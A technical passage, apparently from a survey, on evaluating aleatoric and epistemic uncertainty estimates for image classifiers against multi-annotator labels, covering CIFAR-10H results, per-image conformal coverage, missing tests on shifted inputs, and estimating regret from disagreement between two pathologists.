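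Suppose a classifier reports the true label probabilities for every input. Its regret is zero everywhere, so a perfect epistemic estimate is also zero everywhere and has a failure AUROC of 0.5. A score that measures only ambiguity would reach the highest possible AUROC. Selective classification tests total uncertainty, so its results can't show whether an estimate measures epistemic uncertainty.

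This problem also occurs in practice. In the CIFAR-10H results under log loss, the estimate labelled *aleatoric* ordered the true regret better than the one labelled *epistemic* for 13 of the 14 methods, though often by a small margin. Under 0/1 loss it did so for all 14, and for some the difference was large, such as 0.07 against 0.35 for an ensemble of five networks.

According to Paplhám and colleagues, Mucsányi and colleagues compared nineteen methods in 2024, found rank correlations of at least 0.78 between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates, and took this as a sign that the two estimates measured the same thing. However, the true aleatoric and epistemic values are themselves correlated at 0.87 on CIFAR-10H, because networks make most of their avoidable errors on ambiguous images. Correlated estimates may therefore be accurate. On Pig and Treeversity#6, where the true values did differ,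 combining a method's two estimates brought it only 4% and 9% closer to the best possible trade-off between coverage, risk and regret than using the better estimate alone.

The limited number of votes may strengthen the apparent link between ambiguity and regret. If a patch has a true 60/40 split and a model reports exactly 60%, its Brier regret is zero. Measured against 50 votes, however, its regret averages 0.0096, because the vote share usually differs from the true split by several points. With five votes, the average would be 0.096. A patch on which everyone always agrees has no such error. Measured regret is therefore too high for ambiguous inputs, especially in datasets with few votes per image.

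### Checking coverage input by input

The 90% guarantee of conformal prediction holds only on average over inputs. Hofman and colleagues use repeated labels to check whether it also holds for each image, meaning that the labels in the image's prediction set received at least 90% of its votes. On MiceBone, a DCIC dataset, a standard conformal method reached exactly 90% on average but met this condition on only 74% of images. Another method met it on 79%, but its sets were larger (1.8 labels on average instead of 1.5). Some of these failures may be noise, since an image with five votes fails if even one vote is for a label outside the set.

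They also checked methods that output a set of possible label distributions by testing whether the set contained the annotators' distribution. Again, better coverage required larger sets.

The rest of Hofman and colleagues' benchmark uses ordinary labels and also shows that the choice of task matters. On ImageNet, a plain single network was highly competitive at selective classification, but several methods, including ensembles, clearly beat it at detecting inputs from very different datasets. In active learning on tabular data, choosing examples by total uncertainty consistently worked better than choosing them by epistemic uncertainty, even though epistemic uncertainty is usually favored for showing where more data would help.

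### The missing check on shifted inputs

All these studies used human votes as the truth only for images like those in the training data. Paplhám and colleagues used images from other datasets for detection, which needs no votes, and didn't measure regret on them. These studies therefore didn't test human votes as a substitute for the truth on images unlike the training data, where evaluators most need one.

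Filling the gap with CIFAR-10-C would require people to label its distorted pictures. These pictures are copies of the images that the CIFAR-10H annotators labelled, but those annotators saw the clear versions, so scoring against their votes would count as regret the errors that distortions such as fog make unavoidable.

Simulations can include a shift without this difficulty. Paplhám and colleagues built a one-dimensional example in which the model predicts a number. One region has very little training data but is as common as any other in use. Because they knew the true function and the noise, they could calculate exactly which 20% of inputs each task should reject. The highest-risk and highest-regret sets shared only 26% of their combined inputs. The set that detection flagged shared at most 1% with the high-risk set. The high-risk inputs lay where the data were noisy, the high-regret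 inputs where the model was wrong, and the flagged inputs where training data were sparse.

For a real hospital, two labels per patch are enough to measure average regret under the Brier score. If two pathologists label a patch independently, they disagree with probability $1-\sum_y p(y|x)^2$, which equals the Brier score of the best possible prediction, summed over all labels. The average regret is therefore the model's Brier score minus the disagreement rate. If the model scores 0.30 on 1,000 patches from the new hospital and the pathologists disagree on 12% of them, the average regret is 0.18, so more than half of the loss is avoidable in principle. The 12% has a margin of error of about two percentage points either way if the patches are independent, and the model's score has its own margin of error.

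The same subtraction works for any group of patches, such as those above a confidence threshold, so an evaluator can plot regret against coverage. The subtraction requires no assumption about the kind of shift. But the second pathologist must not see the first one's label, because copying would lower the rate of disagreement and make the model's regret look larger than it is.
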